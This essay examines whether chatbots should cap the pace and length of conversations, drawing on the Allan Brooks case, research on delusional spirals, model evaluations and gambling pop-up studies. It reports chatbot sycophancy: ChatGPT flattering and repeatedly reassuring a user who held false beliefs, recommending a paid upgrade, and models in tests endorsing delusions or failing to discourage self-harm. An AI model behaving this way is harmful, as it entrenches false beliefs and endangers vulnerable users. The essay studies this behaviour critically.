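# Should chatbots limit the pace and length of conversations to protect vulnerable users?

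## The proposal and the argument from gambling

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are programs that reply to whatever a user types. Their conversations have no natural end, and some people have kept one going for hundreds of hours. Since 2025, journalists, clinicians and lawyers have described users who became increasingly convinced of false beliefs during such conversations, sometimes with serious harm to their work, families and health. Companies and legislators have responded with break reminders and, for children, time limits. Gambling regulators have used similar tools for decades. The proposal is to apply these tools to chatbots to protect vulnerable users, meaning people whose age, illness or circumstances put them at higher risk of serious harm from use, whether or not the provider can identify them.

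The case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, is one of the best documented. On 6 May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. The conversation that followed took 300 hours over 21 days, or about fourteen hours a day, according to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of an August 2025 New York Times investigation. (A later profile, *Man vs. Machine* by Milton (2026), gives 19 days.) ChatGPT's replies persuaded Brooks that he had founded a new branch of mathematics, and then that it could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. He wrote to warn the US National Security Agency. He skipped meals and slept little. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each reply reassured him. Brooks stopped believing in the theory when he described it to Gemini, whose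 reply put the chance of its being true at close to zero.

Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript for the New York Times, argued for the simplest version of the proposal, which is that companies should interrupt excessively long conversations and suggest that the user get some sleep. The case makes this proposal attractive but doesn't prove it. Vasan saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant, but his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Some of his friends shared his excitement. We can't know whether spending fewer hours with the chatbot during those three weeks would have changed what happened to him.

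Brooks's case seems to have involved both sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and a delusional spiral, a series of exchanges in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false claims. Other people have reported such spirals too. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) gathered the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Pacing is supposed to prevent the harm of belief entrenchment, in which a person comes to hold a belief more firmly, or to resist contrary evidence more strongly, without good new evidence for the belief.

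### How a chatbot conversation works

A conversation consists of turns, in each of which the user sends a message and the chatbot replies. The language model that writes the replies does not change between turns and by itself retains nothing from earlier ones, so the surrounding software supplies the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, the input at each turn contains all the previous messages and replies plus the new message. The earlier text is called the context, and each reply depends on both the context and the new message.

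The Brooks transcript contains more than 5,000 exchanges, with about 90,000 words from Brooks and over a million from ChatGPT, or about 18 words a message and 200 a reply. At those rates, the input for the hundredth reply in a single conversation would be about 21,600 words long. ChatGPT's earlier replies would make up more than 90 per cent of it, and the user's latest message less than 0.1 per cent. A sceptical question from the user therefore comes at the end of a very long text in which the matter already looks settled.

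Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, compared the process to improvised theatre, in which each actor adds to the scene so far. In a small test of the idea, the New York Times reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of the Brooks conversation, each of fewer than 20 messages, and asked for the next reply. Both models continued the story much as ChatGPT had, whichever part they were given, but Gemini rejected the same story when Brooks presented it in a new conversation. The contrast is suggestive, though it rests on one transcript and on models that their makers have since replaced several times. However, Milton also reports that when Brooks had asked Gemini a leading question about a week earlier, it answered that he would rank with Einstein if the theory held. Starting a new conversation is of limited help to a user who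 repeats the story in the first message.

A model's context has a maximum size, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's current models take up to a million tokens, and a transcript as long as Brooks's would exceed even that. Some chat applications then drop the oldest text. Others use compaction, in which, as Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* explains, the model replaces the conversation so far with a summary. The gist of an early false claim can therefore remain after the original passage is gone. Anthropic also warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, an effect that engineers call context rot and that is unrelated to flattery.

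A new conversation may not start empty, either. ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024, at first a list of facts the user had asked it to keep. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an update in April 2025 added material from past chats that was not on that list, and a version released in 2026 runs in the background and condenses many conversations into a picture of the user. The stated aim is for future conversations to start from shared context. Brooks asked about pi the month after the 2025 update, and Toner suspected that the feature made such episodes worse because a new chat could carry over material from earlier ones.

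For that reason, a context reset here means starting again without the earlier conversation shaping the replies, which takes more than opening a new window. Users can switch memory off, but deleting the chat alone may not be enough. OpenAI tells users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

### The kinds of limit

A pacing intervention is any measure that interrupts, slows or ends use of a product because of how long or how fast someone is using it. The mildest is the break reminder, a message suggesting a pause that the user can dismiss. A forced break is a pause of fixed length that the user cannot skip. A session cap ends use after a maximum time or number of messages, per session or per day. A tempo limit sets a minimum delay between actions, such as two spins of a slot machine or two chatbot replies. Gambling research has a further category,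 the pop-up message, which appears over a game during play and gives information or prompts the player to reflect.

These measures differ in what they limit, whether the user can dismiss them, who sets them, and whether the chatbot keeps the conversation's context afterwards.

| Measure | What it limits | Can the user dismiss it? | Who may set it | Does the context survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
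| Break reminder | Nothing; elapsed time triggers it | Yes | Company or law | Yes |
| Pop-up message | Nothing; it appears during play | Usually | Gambling operator or regulator | A slot machine has none |
| Forced break | Unbroken time | No | Company, operator or regulator | Yes, unless a reset comes with it |
| Session cap | Total time or messages | No, though whoever set it may raise it | User, parent, company or law | Yes, unless a reset comes with it |
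| Tempo limit | Speed | No | Company, operator or regulator | Yes |
| Context reset | Neither time nor speed; it removes text | Depends on the design | User or company | No |

A limit affects different people depending on what it counts. A cap of fifty messages stops a fast typist within the hour but may never affect someone who writes three long messages an evening, while a cap on hours does the reverse. It also matters who sets the limit, because a voluntary tool protects only those who choose it. Uptake, the share of people offered a voluntary tool who use it, is therefore a major subject in gambling research. Control can also be shared, as in California's SB 1119 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026), which will cap children's use of companion chatbots by default from July 2027 and let only a parent change the setting.

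The question of whether context survives a break does not arise in gambling, because a slot machine's next spin does not depend on the last one. A player who returns after an hour faces the same odds as before. A chatbot's replies do depend on the earlier conversation, and a user who returns to an open chat after an hour continues from the same text. The break may have changed the user, but it did not change that context. The context reset is the only measure in the table that does, and it counts as a pacing intervention only when length or speed of use triggers it.

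Chatbot companies commonly limit how many messages a free user may send, to save computing costs and sell subscriptions. Such a quota is a pacing intervention, specifically a session cap, because it ends use based on how much a person has used, and the definition covers any measure that does this, whatever its motive. But users can pay to lift this cap. Brooks hit the free version's limit in his first week and paid $20 a month to continue, a small sum to a man who believed his ideas might be worth millions. In Milton's account, ChatGPT had recommended the upgrade in its own replies. The users keenest to continue are the most likely to pay to lift a limit, and they may be the ones who most need it.

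The other awkward case is a reminder that covers the screen until the user clicks it away. OpenAI introduced roughly this kind of reminder in August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a box asking whether "this is a good time for a break", with a button marked "Keep chatting". This is a break reminder because the user decides when the interruption ends and can end it in under a second, although one could call it a very short forced break, since the user has to click before going on. If the button stayed grey for thirty seconds, the same box would be a forced break. The distinction matters because a study of one kind is weak evidence about the other.

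### Why gambling is the comparison

Slot machines and chatbots both lack a built-in stopping point. A slot machine offers a new bet every few seconds, and the player never has to pause and decide whether to go on. People lose track of the time and of how much they have spent. A chatbot likewise answers within seconds, at any hour, and the answer often invites another message. ChatGPT's replies to Brooks kept ending with offers, such as writing a thesis or naming the theory. The first conversation ran past midnight and resumed early the next day. Pacing interventions are meant to give chatbots the stopping point they lack.

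Chatbot companies and gambling operators are less alike in their business interests. A gambling operator can expect to earn from each further bet, whereas a chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind each further reply. OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent, though it does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. A chatbot company may therefore have less to lose than a casino from ending a user's fourteen-hour day, but may still have reason to avoid anything that sends subscribers to a competitor.

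The practical reason for looking to gambling is that there is evidence on its protective tools. Regulators in different places have required different tools, so researchers can compare them. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) gives examples. Swiss casinos must exclude people they believe to be gambling beyond their means. French online operators must verify players' identities and display a warning and information about the available tools. Some Australian states enforce a mandatory code of practice, while others let the industry write its own. Online operators also hold account records, so researchers in one of the reviewed studies could follow almost 50,000 gamblers. No research on this scale preceded the introduction of break reminders in chatbots.

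Little of the research on gambling tools concerns pacing. Riley and colleagues reviewed 55 studies published between January 2015 and July 2022, of which nine concerned pop-up messages, four forced breaks and one the speed of play. The others dealt with measures such as self-exclusion (in which gamblers ban themselves from a venue or site), spending limits, and personal feedback about past play. The reviewers judged the research generally well conducted, but noted that many of the quantitative studies did not account for confounders, the other differences between people who encounter a tool and those who do not. For example, gamblers who volunteer for a limit may already have decided to cut down, and would have gambled less even without it.

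Randomised trials deal with that problem by assigning people by chance to receive a tool or go without, so that any later difference between the groups, beyond what luck would produce, must come from the tool. Researchers often express the size of this difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups (a measure of how widely individuals vary), with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The scale lets readers compare a study that counted minutes with one that counted dollars.

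### The argument in five premises

The case for carrying these tools over to chatbots has the following form.

1. Long conversations entrench false beliefs in some users.
2. Pacing tools change gambling behaviour.
3. People do not simply ignore or evade them.
4. What works on gambling works on beliefs.
5. The cost to other users is acceptable.

Therefore chatbots should limit the pace and length of conversations to protect vulnerable users.

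The following sections test each premise in turn. The conclusion depends on all five, except that direct trials of breaks and caps with chatbot users, where they exist, could replace premises 2 to 4.

Premise 1 is a causal claim. Long conversations and firm false beliefs could go together because length strengthens belief, because a person gripped by an idea keeps talking about it, or because something else, such as a manic episode, causes both the belief and the sleepless hours. A limit on length addresses the cause only in the first case, although shorter hours might still help a manic person. A cap of two hours a day would have held Brooks to 42 hours over the three weeks instead of 300. But by Milton's count, the extravagant praise began within 36 messages of the first question about pi, and a daily cap might well have allowed all of those messages.

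Premises 2 and 3 separate how a tool affects the people it reaches from how many people it reaches. A single headline figure can blur the two. Suppose a voluntary limit halves the gambling of everyone who adopts it, and two people in a hundred do. If those two are average gamblers, total gambling falls by one per cent. If they are the heaviest gamblers, it falls by much more. If they were never at risk, the tool has protected nobody. Compulsory tools avoid the problem of uptake, but people can evade them by going to another gambling venue or opening another chatbot.

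Premise 4 is the most important because the evidence from gambling applies to chatbots only if it holds. Gambling studies mostly measure money and time, which the tools directly limit, so they provide little evidence about beliefs. A belief can persist through a week away from the screen, and the conversation that fed it may be unchanged when the user returns. But a pause also gives the user a chance to sleep, eat, or discuss the idea with someone who hasn't spent three weeks absorbed in it, all of which are ordinary ways people come to doubt a belief. Experiments are needed to test whether pauses weaken these beliefs.

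Premise 5 is partly a moral judgement. Most people who talk to a chatbot for hours are not in a delusional spiral. They may be writing a thesis or debugging a program, or may have nobody else to talk to at three in the morning. How much a limit burdens them depends on its kind. A break reminder takes one click to dismiss, so premise 5 is easy to accept, but the argument then depends heavily on premise 3 because users can so easily ignore the reminder. A session cap that nobody can dismiss is harder to ignore, but it would also interrupt the person writing a thesis, which makes premise 5 harder to accept.

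## Do long conversations entrench false beliefs?

Heavy use, emotional dependence and clinical delusion often accompany belief entrenchment, but each can occur without it. A programmer who spends ten hours debugging with a chatbot is a heavy user whose beliefs about the world may not change. Beliefs can also become entrenched after very light use, as when someone chats about the flu vaccine for ten minutes, learns nothing about its safety and leaves surer that it is dangerous. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating emotional dependence as a behavioural addiction that can interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations). But a person can be strongly attached to a chatbot without believing anything false about it.

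A clinical delusion is a symptom of illness. Moore and colleagues follow the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis in defining delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Allan Brooks gave up his theory once Gemini contradicted it. If his therapist was right, Brooks used a chatbot heavily and became entrenched in a false belief, but was not clinically delusional.

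A timer can detect only heavy use, which is a poor guide to whether someone is having delusions. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 survey reports of mental harm linked to chatbots. Raters found delusions in 102 reports, but only 42 of the 185 mentioned intensive use, so at least 60 reports described delusions without mentioning it. Some of those people probably did use chatbots intensively, but the figures don't support the idea that delusions arise only in very long sessions.

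### What the logs of harmed users contain

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who reported harm, totaling 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. After reading samples, the team drew up 28 codes, or labels for things a message might contain, such as a user endorsing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fit each message on a scale from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match, but the codes on self-harm and violence, and a few others, required at least 9.

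To check Gemini's labels, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves. Gemini agreed with the human majority on 77.9 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57. The human coders agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.61 on a similar scale. The label for users endorsing a delusion is less reliable than these averages suggest, since the human majority accepted it for eight of the 12 sampled messages to which Gemini gave it.

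With that margin of error, 15.5 per cent of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 29.4 per cent of the chatbots' replies endorsed a delusion. Both figures are averages of the participants' individual rates, so a person with 125 messages counts as much as one with 121,415. Chatbots seem to have contributed much of the delusional content, although their replies tend to be longer than users' messages (about eleven times as long in Brooks's case) and so are more likely to be flagged. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of how user and chatbot influence each other. In that model, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages did the most to sustain delusional content.

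The analysis of length bears most directly on premise 1. For each code, Moore and colleagues compared messages that carried it with messages that did not, at the same relative position in their conversations, and estimated how many messages were still to come. The regression has this form:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the code is present, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

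The ratio between the two groups, *e*^β₁, was above two for messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. Replies that presented the chatbot as sentient, overstated its abilities or gave the user's ideas grand significance also went with longer conversations.

At a given relative position in a conversation, say halfway through, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length, so the regression shows only that these messages are more common in long conversations. The messages may have prolonged the conversations, or long conversations may have produced them, and Moore and colleagues allow for both. None of the 28 codes tracks how firmly a user holds a belief from week to week.

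The study's participants volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them. Many came through a support group, some through journalists, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study had no comparison group of people who talked for just as long and came to no harm, and the researchers had no diagnoses for the participants. The logs can therefore show what happens in a delusional spiral, but not how often long conversations lead to one or whether short conversations do so less often.

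Long use can mean a long conversation or many conversations over time. The median conversation had 14 messages, while the longest had 5,067. One participant had 984 conversations over 583 days. A limit on each conversation would affect someone like that very differently from a limit on total use. Most of the research described below concerns single conversations.

### Longer context changes the replies

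Researchers can test a chatbot's side of the problem experimentally by giving a model the same conversation at several lengths. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *DelusionEval*, using real histories from 18 users who had reported harm. They cut the logs into extracts of up to 20 messages and kept 589 in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours linked to delusional spirals. They gave the model under test each extract, up to and including one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed the behaviour.

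The researchers did not add the new reply to the conversation. For the user's next message, they returned to the original transcript, including the original chatbot's replies, and again asked for one reply. This keeps the history identical for every model, but if a model would have steered the user away from the delusion at the start, the later messages don't reflect that.

The researchers tested 16 models. The table gives the results for two of the 16 behaviours, with GPT-5.4 at its default setting and the Qwen models on low reasoning effort.

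| Model | Replies endorsing a delusion (%) | Replies discouraging self-harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4.0 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 28.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 37.4 |
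| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 37.4 |
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 28.0 |

Newer and larger models did not always do better. The test did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026, and the table can't be used to estimate their rates.

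The gap between the models and the original transcripts overstates the progress. The researchers picked the extracts because the original replies were bad, so almost any second attempt would look better. The original replies, most of them written by GPT-4o, scored 86.2 per cent across the four behaviours that the researchers class as delusional. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, it scored 50.3 per cent. Some of that fall may also have occurred because the test left out features of the ChatGPT application, such as memory.

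The team tested the effect of length only on GPT-5.4, restoring up to 400 of the messages that had preceded each extract. In extracts where users had voiced suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 per cent with no extra messages to 41.1 per cent with 350, or about three percentage points per hundred messages.

A longer history also contains more bad replies for a model to imitate, and imitation alone might explain the rise. To separate the effect of length from imitation, the researchers fitted a regression with one term for the number of extra messages and another for the share of earlier replies that already showed the behaviour. With that share held constant, each additional hundred messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about four points and of romantic or companionable ones by about six, and lowered the rate of discouraging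 self-harm or violence by about four. Extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy or on active encouragement of harm.

This is the best evidence that conversation length affects a chatbot's behaviour, though it has weaknesses. The self-harm figures start from 40 extracts from six people. At each length, the researchers kept only cases with enough earlier messages, so the set of cases at 350 messages differs somewhat from the set at zero. More importantly, the regression accounts for the chatbot's earlier behaviour but not the user's. Restoring 350 messages also restores everything the user wrote in them, which may be more disturbed than anything in the extract. The researchers did not test whether length alone has the effect, for example by adding 350 messages about cooking instead.

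In the experiment, GPT-5.4 received 350 extra messages all at once, so its replies changed because the text was longer, not because time had passed. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a conversation that took one sleepless night from one spread over a month of short evenings.

Length also mattered much less than the choice of model. On the four delusional behaviours, GPT-5.4 averaged 15.6 per cent and Grok 4.20 averaged 70.0, a gap of 54 points. At four points per hundred messages, 350 extra messages would add about 14 points. Other models may be more sensitive to length than GPT-5.4, which was among the most cautious tested. But on these numbers, a Grok user could reduce the risk far more by switching chatbots than by keeping conversations short.

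These tests used the developer interface, which lets programs send text straight to a model, whereas most people use a website or an app. Results can differ greatly between the two. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the website and half through the developer interface. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracies, grand theories or manic ideas, and research assistants copied its messages into the website by hand. They graded each reply for bad behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and good ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help.

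ChatGPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the developer interface as on the website. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but by a smaller margin. Its rate of bad behaviour there was about a third of ChatGPT-4o's, although it still flattered the user about once a turn. The developer version of ChatGPT-5 changed within two months under the same name. In August 2025 its bad behaviours outnumbered the good about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Published figures of this kind, including DelusionEval's, can go out of date without anyone outside the company knowing.

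The audit also shows that replies need not get worse as a conversation goes on. On the website, ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that. ChatGPT-5 made few such suggestions at first and more as the conversation continued, as a chatbot should when talking to someone in trouble. Twenty turns is short compared with the conversations in the logs, and a model that improves over twenty turns might still get worse over five hundred. But if whether replies improve or get worse depends on how a company trains and configures its chatbot, the company can change that without limiting anyone's time.

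### How agreement could move a reasonable person

All of that evidence concerns what chatbots write, but Premise 1 is about what users come to believe. It needs an explanation of how agreeable replies could strengthen a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether this could happen to someone who reasons well.

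Their imaginary user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe. In each round she states a view, and the chance that she says "dangerous" equals the probability she currently gives to their being dangerous. The chatbot then has two facts, such as a study's result and a news report about a side effect, and reports one of them. If vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to "safe" and a 40 per cent chance of pointing to "dangerous". If they are dangerous, the chances are reversed.

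An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view she has just stated, true or not. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(dangerous | reply) = P(reply | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ [P(reply | dangerous) × P(dangerous) + P(reply | safe) × P(safe)]

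Suppose she starts out 50 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous and happens to say that they worry her. The sycophantic chatbot reports a severe allergic reaction. She gives such a report a probability of 0.6 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.4 if they are safe, so her confidence rises to 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 60 per cent. She is now more likely to voice the worry again. If she does, and the chatbot agrees again, her confidence rises to 69 per cent. Each such reply multiplies the odds by 1.5, so her confidence passes 99 per cent once replies suggesting danger outnumber replies suggesting safety by twelve.

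Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. The rate was significantly higher even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached half when every reply was. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of what the user had said, misled fewer people at every level. Falsehoods alone misled some users, but more were misled when the chatbot's replies followed the user's opinions and those opinions followed the replies in turn.

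The researchers then restricted the chatbot to true statements. Fewer users were misled, but the rate still rose with sycophancy, and the rise was significant when one reply in ten was sycophantic. This is because, even though vaccines are safe in the model, there is a 64 per cent chance in any round that at least one of the two facts suggests otherwise (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), so in most rounds the chatbot can find a true fact that supports the user's fear. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but did not solve the problem. For warned users, a sycophantic chatbot restricted to true statements was more dangerous than one that could make things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

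The model shows that false beliefs can become entrenched in people who are neither stupid nor ill, but not how often this happens to real people. The model's user hears about vaccines only from the chatbot, whereas most people have doctors, relatives and newspapers, and Brooks had a second chatbot. In the basic version, the "ideal" user of the title reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. The version with a warning is a better test of an ideal reasoner, and the risk there was much smaller.

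In the model, conversation length matters indirectly, by amplifying the effect of the chatbot's replies. Users need some minimum number of exchanges to become nearly certain, so a very short conversation can't produce a full spiral. But with an impartial chatbot, further exchanges lead the user towards the truth. The total number of exchanges across sessions is what matters, since beliefs in the model don't fade from one session to the next.

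### Longer dialogues with simulated users

A second simulation, which used language models instead of equations, gives some support to this picture. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) started with posts by 1,166 Reddit users who had written at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. For comparison, they took a much larger group from forums on topics such as cooking and engineering, matched for how much people posted and how they wrote. They gave a language model five posts by each person and had it imitate that person for 34 turns of conversation with GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B.

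The researchers trained a classifier to score each turn from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to posts from the first set of forums. The score rose by about 0.02 a turn for simulated users from those forums, with all three chatbots, and fell by a little over 0.01 for the comparison group. The rise was steepest when conversations turned to whether reality is fake or a simulation. In those conversations, the chatbots often answered that philosophers had proposed such theories, or that it is hard to prove what is real.

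The team then kept the conversations the same length but changed the replies by adding the current score to the chatbot's instructions before each turn. Its replies became more cautious and stopped elaborating on the user's premises, and the score now fell by 0.017 to 0.019 a turn, depending on the chatbot. Two people read 100 of the conversations and judged whether the delusion-related language was decreasing. Their judgements matched the expected result in 88 per cent of cases, with a decrease expected only where the chatbot had received the score. A 34-turn conversation could therefore raise or lower the amount of delusion-related language depending on how the chatbot answered, much as in the Bayesian model.

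But no humans took part in these conversations. A language model told to imitate five posts about paranoia may drift further into paranoia because it continues patterns, and Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that conversations between two models may be self-reinforcing. The score also measures vocabulary and theme, so a person who describes a feeling of unreality would score highly even if they knew the world was real. The experiment is good evidence that changing a chatbot's replies changes the course of a conversation, but weak evidence that it would change anyone's convictions.

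### People who are becoming unwell may talk longer

The main alternative to premise 1 reverses cause and effect. Mania, a state of abnormally raised mood and energy, makes people sleep little, talk a great deal and form grand ideas. Someone entering a manic episode could easily have a fourteen-hour chatbot conversation full of supposed world-changing discoveries, and its length would then be a symptom of the mania. Nina Vasan saw signs of such an episode in Brooks's transcript. If this explanation holds generally, long conversations and delusional talk would be correlated even if chatbots had no influence on belief.

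In some clinical cases, a chatbot appears to have reinforced delusions that had another cause. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drugs had set off the episode, but the chatbot's replies appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice, which is a harm in itself.

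Other cases are harder to explain this way. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and gradually started asking it for personal advice. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT's replies consistently supported the idea. He was admitted to a psychiatric ward with severe mania. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions.

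In this case, heavy use began with ordinary work before anyone noticed symptoms, which counts against the idea that the illness caused the heavy use. But the lack of a history of mania is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone who has a first manic episode lacks one, and first episodes are common in early adulthood. The shift from thesis work to confiding intimate matters could as easily have been an early sign of the illness as a cause of it.

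The order of events is just as ambiguous in Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026), which describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions of grandeur after a week without sleep. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, and her doctors investigated her extensively for physical illness.

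In a larger study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched medical records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for psychotic episodes in which chatbots were recorded as playing a role. Such cases were rare among the 215,712 mental health patients whose records were searched, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61 per cent of the cases were in patients having their first episode of psychosis.

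That concentration is compatible with causation in either direction. Chatbots may help bring on first episodes in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or stayed well for longer. Or people in a first episode may be the most likely to take strange new experiences to a chatbot, because they have no diagnosis, no psychiatrist and no idea yet what is happening to them. Clinicians may also ask new patients more questions about what preceded the illness. The count excludes anyone like Brooks who never became a psychiatric patient, so it measures how common the severe cases are and gives little information about milder entrenchment.

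Causation may run both ways. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a person's existing vulnerabilities and pattern of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. On this account, someone who is becoming unwell talks for longer, the longer context makes the replies worse, and the replies strengthen the belief. The first step is familiar from psychiatry. The experiments support the second, at least for GPT-5.4. The evidence for the third is case reports, the Bayesian model, and people such as Brooks who changed their minds once they received a different answer.

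If illness usually comes before very long sessions, those sessions may be more useful as a warning sign than as something to limit. If illness and agreeable replies reinforce each other, either a limit or a chatbot that disagrees with the user might interrupt the cycle.

None of these studies measured how firmly people held a belief before, during and after long conversations. Moore and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time and are designed to avoid harming them. A trial could randomly assign healthy adults to have ten or a hundred exchanges about a harmless false claim, with either an agreeable or an impartial chatbot, and ask how sure they were of the claim at each stage. Until someone runs such a trial, premise 1 is well supported for the replies of at least one chatbot but only plausible for the people who read them.

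## Pop-up messages in gambling

Pop-up messages are the gambling tool most like a chatbot's break reminder, so they are a good first test of premise 2, that pacing tools change gambling behaviour. They have a moderate average effect in experiments, most of which were done in laboratories, but seem to have much less effect on real gambling sites. In one field study, about one in a hundred long sessions ended when the message appeared, and randomised trials with more than 14,000 customers found no reduction in gambling.

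### How a pop-up could change behaviour

The usual rationale for pop-up messages is that players become so absorbed that they lose awareness of their surroundings, which psychologists call dissociation, and that a box covering the game may bring their attention back. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2016) describes an experiment in which 83 per cent of the students who saw a pop-up could later recall its content, compared with 15.6 per cent of those who saw a fixed sign.

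The wording may help too. Informative messages correct mistaken beliefs, such as that a machine is due to pay out. Self-appraisal messages use questions instead. The rationale for the questions is that people can know the odds and still gamble too much, and that they resist advice less when the decision remains theirs.

Caillon, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior, Craving, and Cognitions*, showed some gamblers statements such as "All gambling games are part chance" and others questions such as "Have you spent more money than you intended?" Other messages report what the player has done. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014), in *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective*, studied one on the Austrian site win2day that read, "You have now played 1,000 slot games. Do you want to continue?" The hourly "reality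 check" in the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-Up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (2023) showed players how long they had been logged in, how much they had bet and how much they had won or lost.

Galipeau, Jacques and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effects of Prevention Messages for Electronic Gambling Machines on Behaviors and Cognitions* that the timing of messages varies even more than their wording. One laboratory experiment interrupted play for seven seconds every 15 games, which would be about once a minute on an ordinary slot machine. The win2day message appeared after 1,000 games, or roughly an hour. In another study, a message after 30 minutes reached more players than one after an hour but did no more to reduce their gambling.

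### The average effect across studies

A meta-analysis by Bjørseth and colleagues (2021), which Galipeau and colleagues relied on when planning their own trial, pooled 18 studies from 2006 to 2019. It found a medium average effect on behaviour, such as money spent, speed of play or keeping to a limit (g = 0.505, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.256 to 0.746). The average effect on cognitions, a broad category that includes beliefs, was between small and medium (g = 0.413, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.115 to 0.707).

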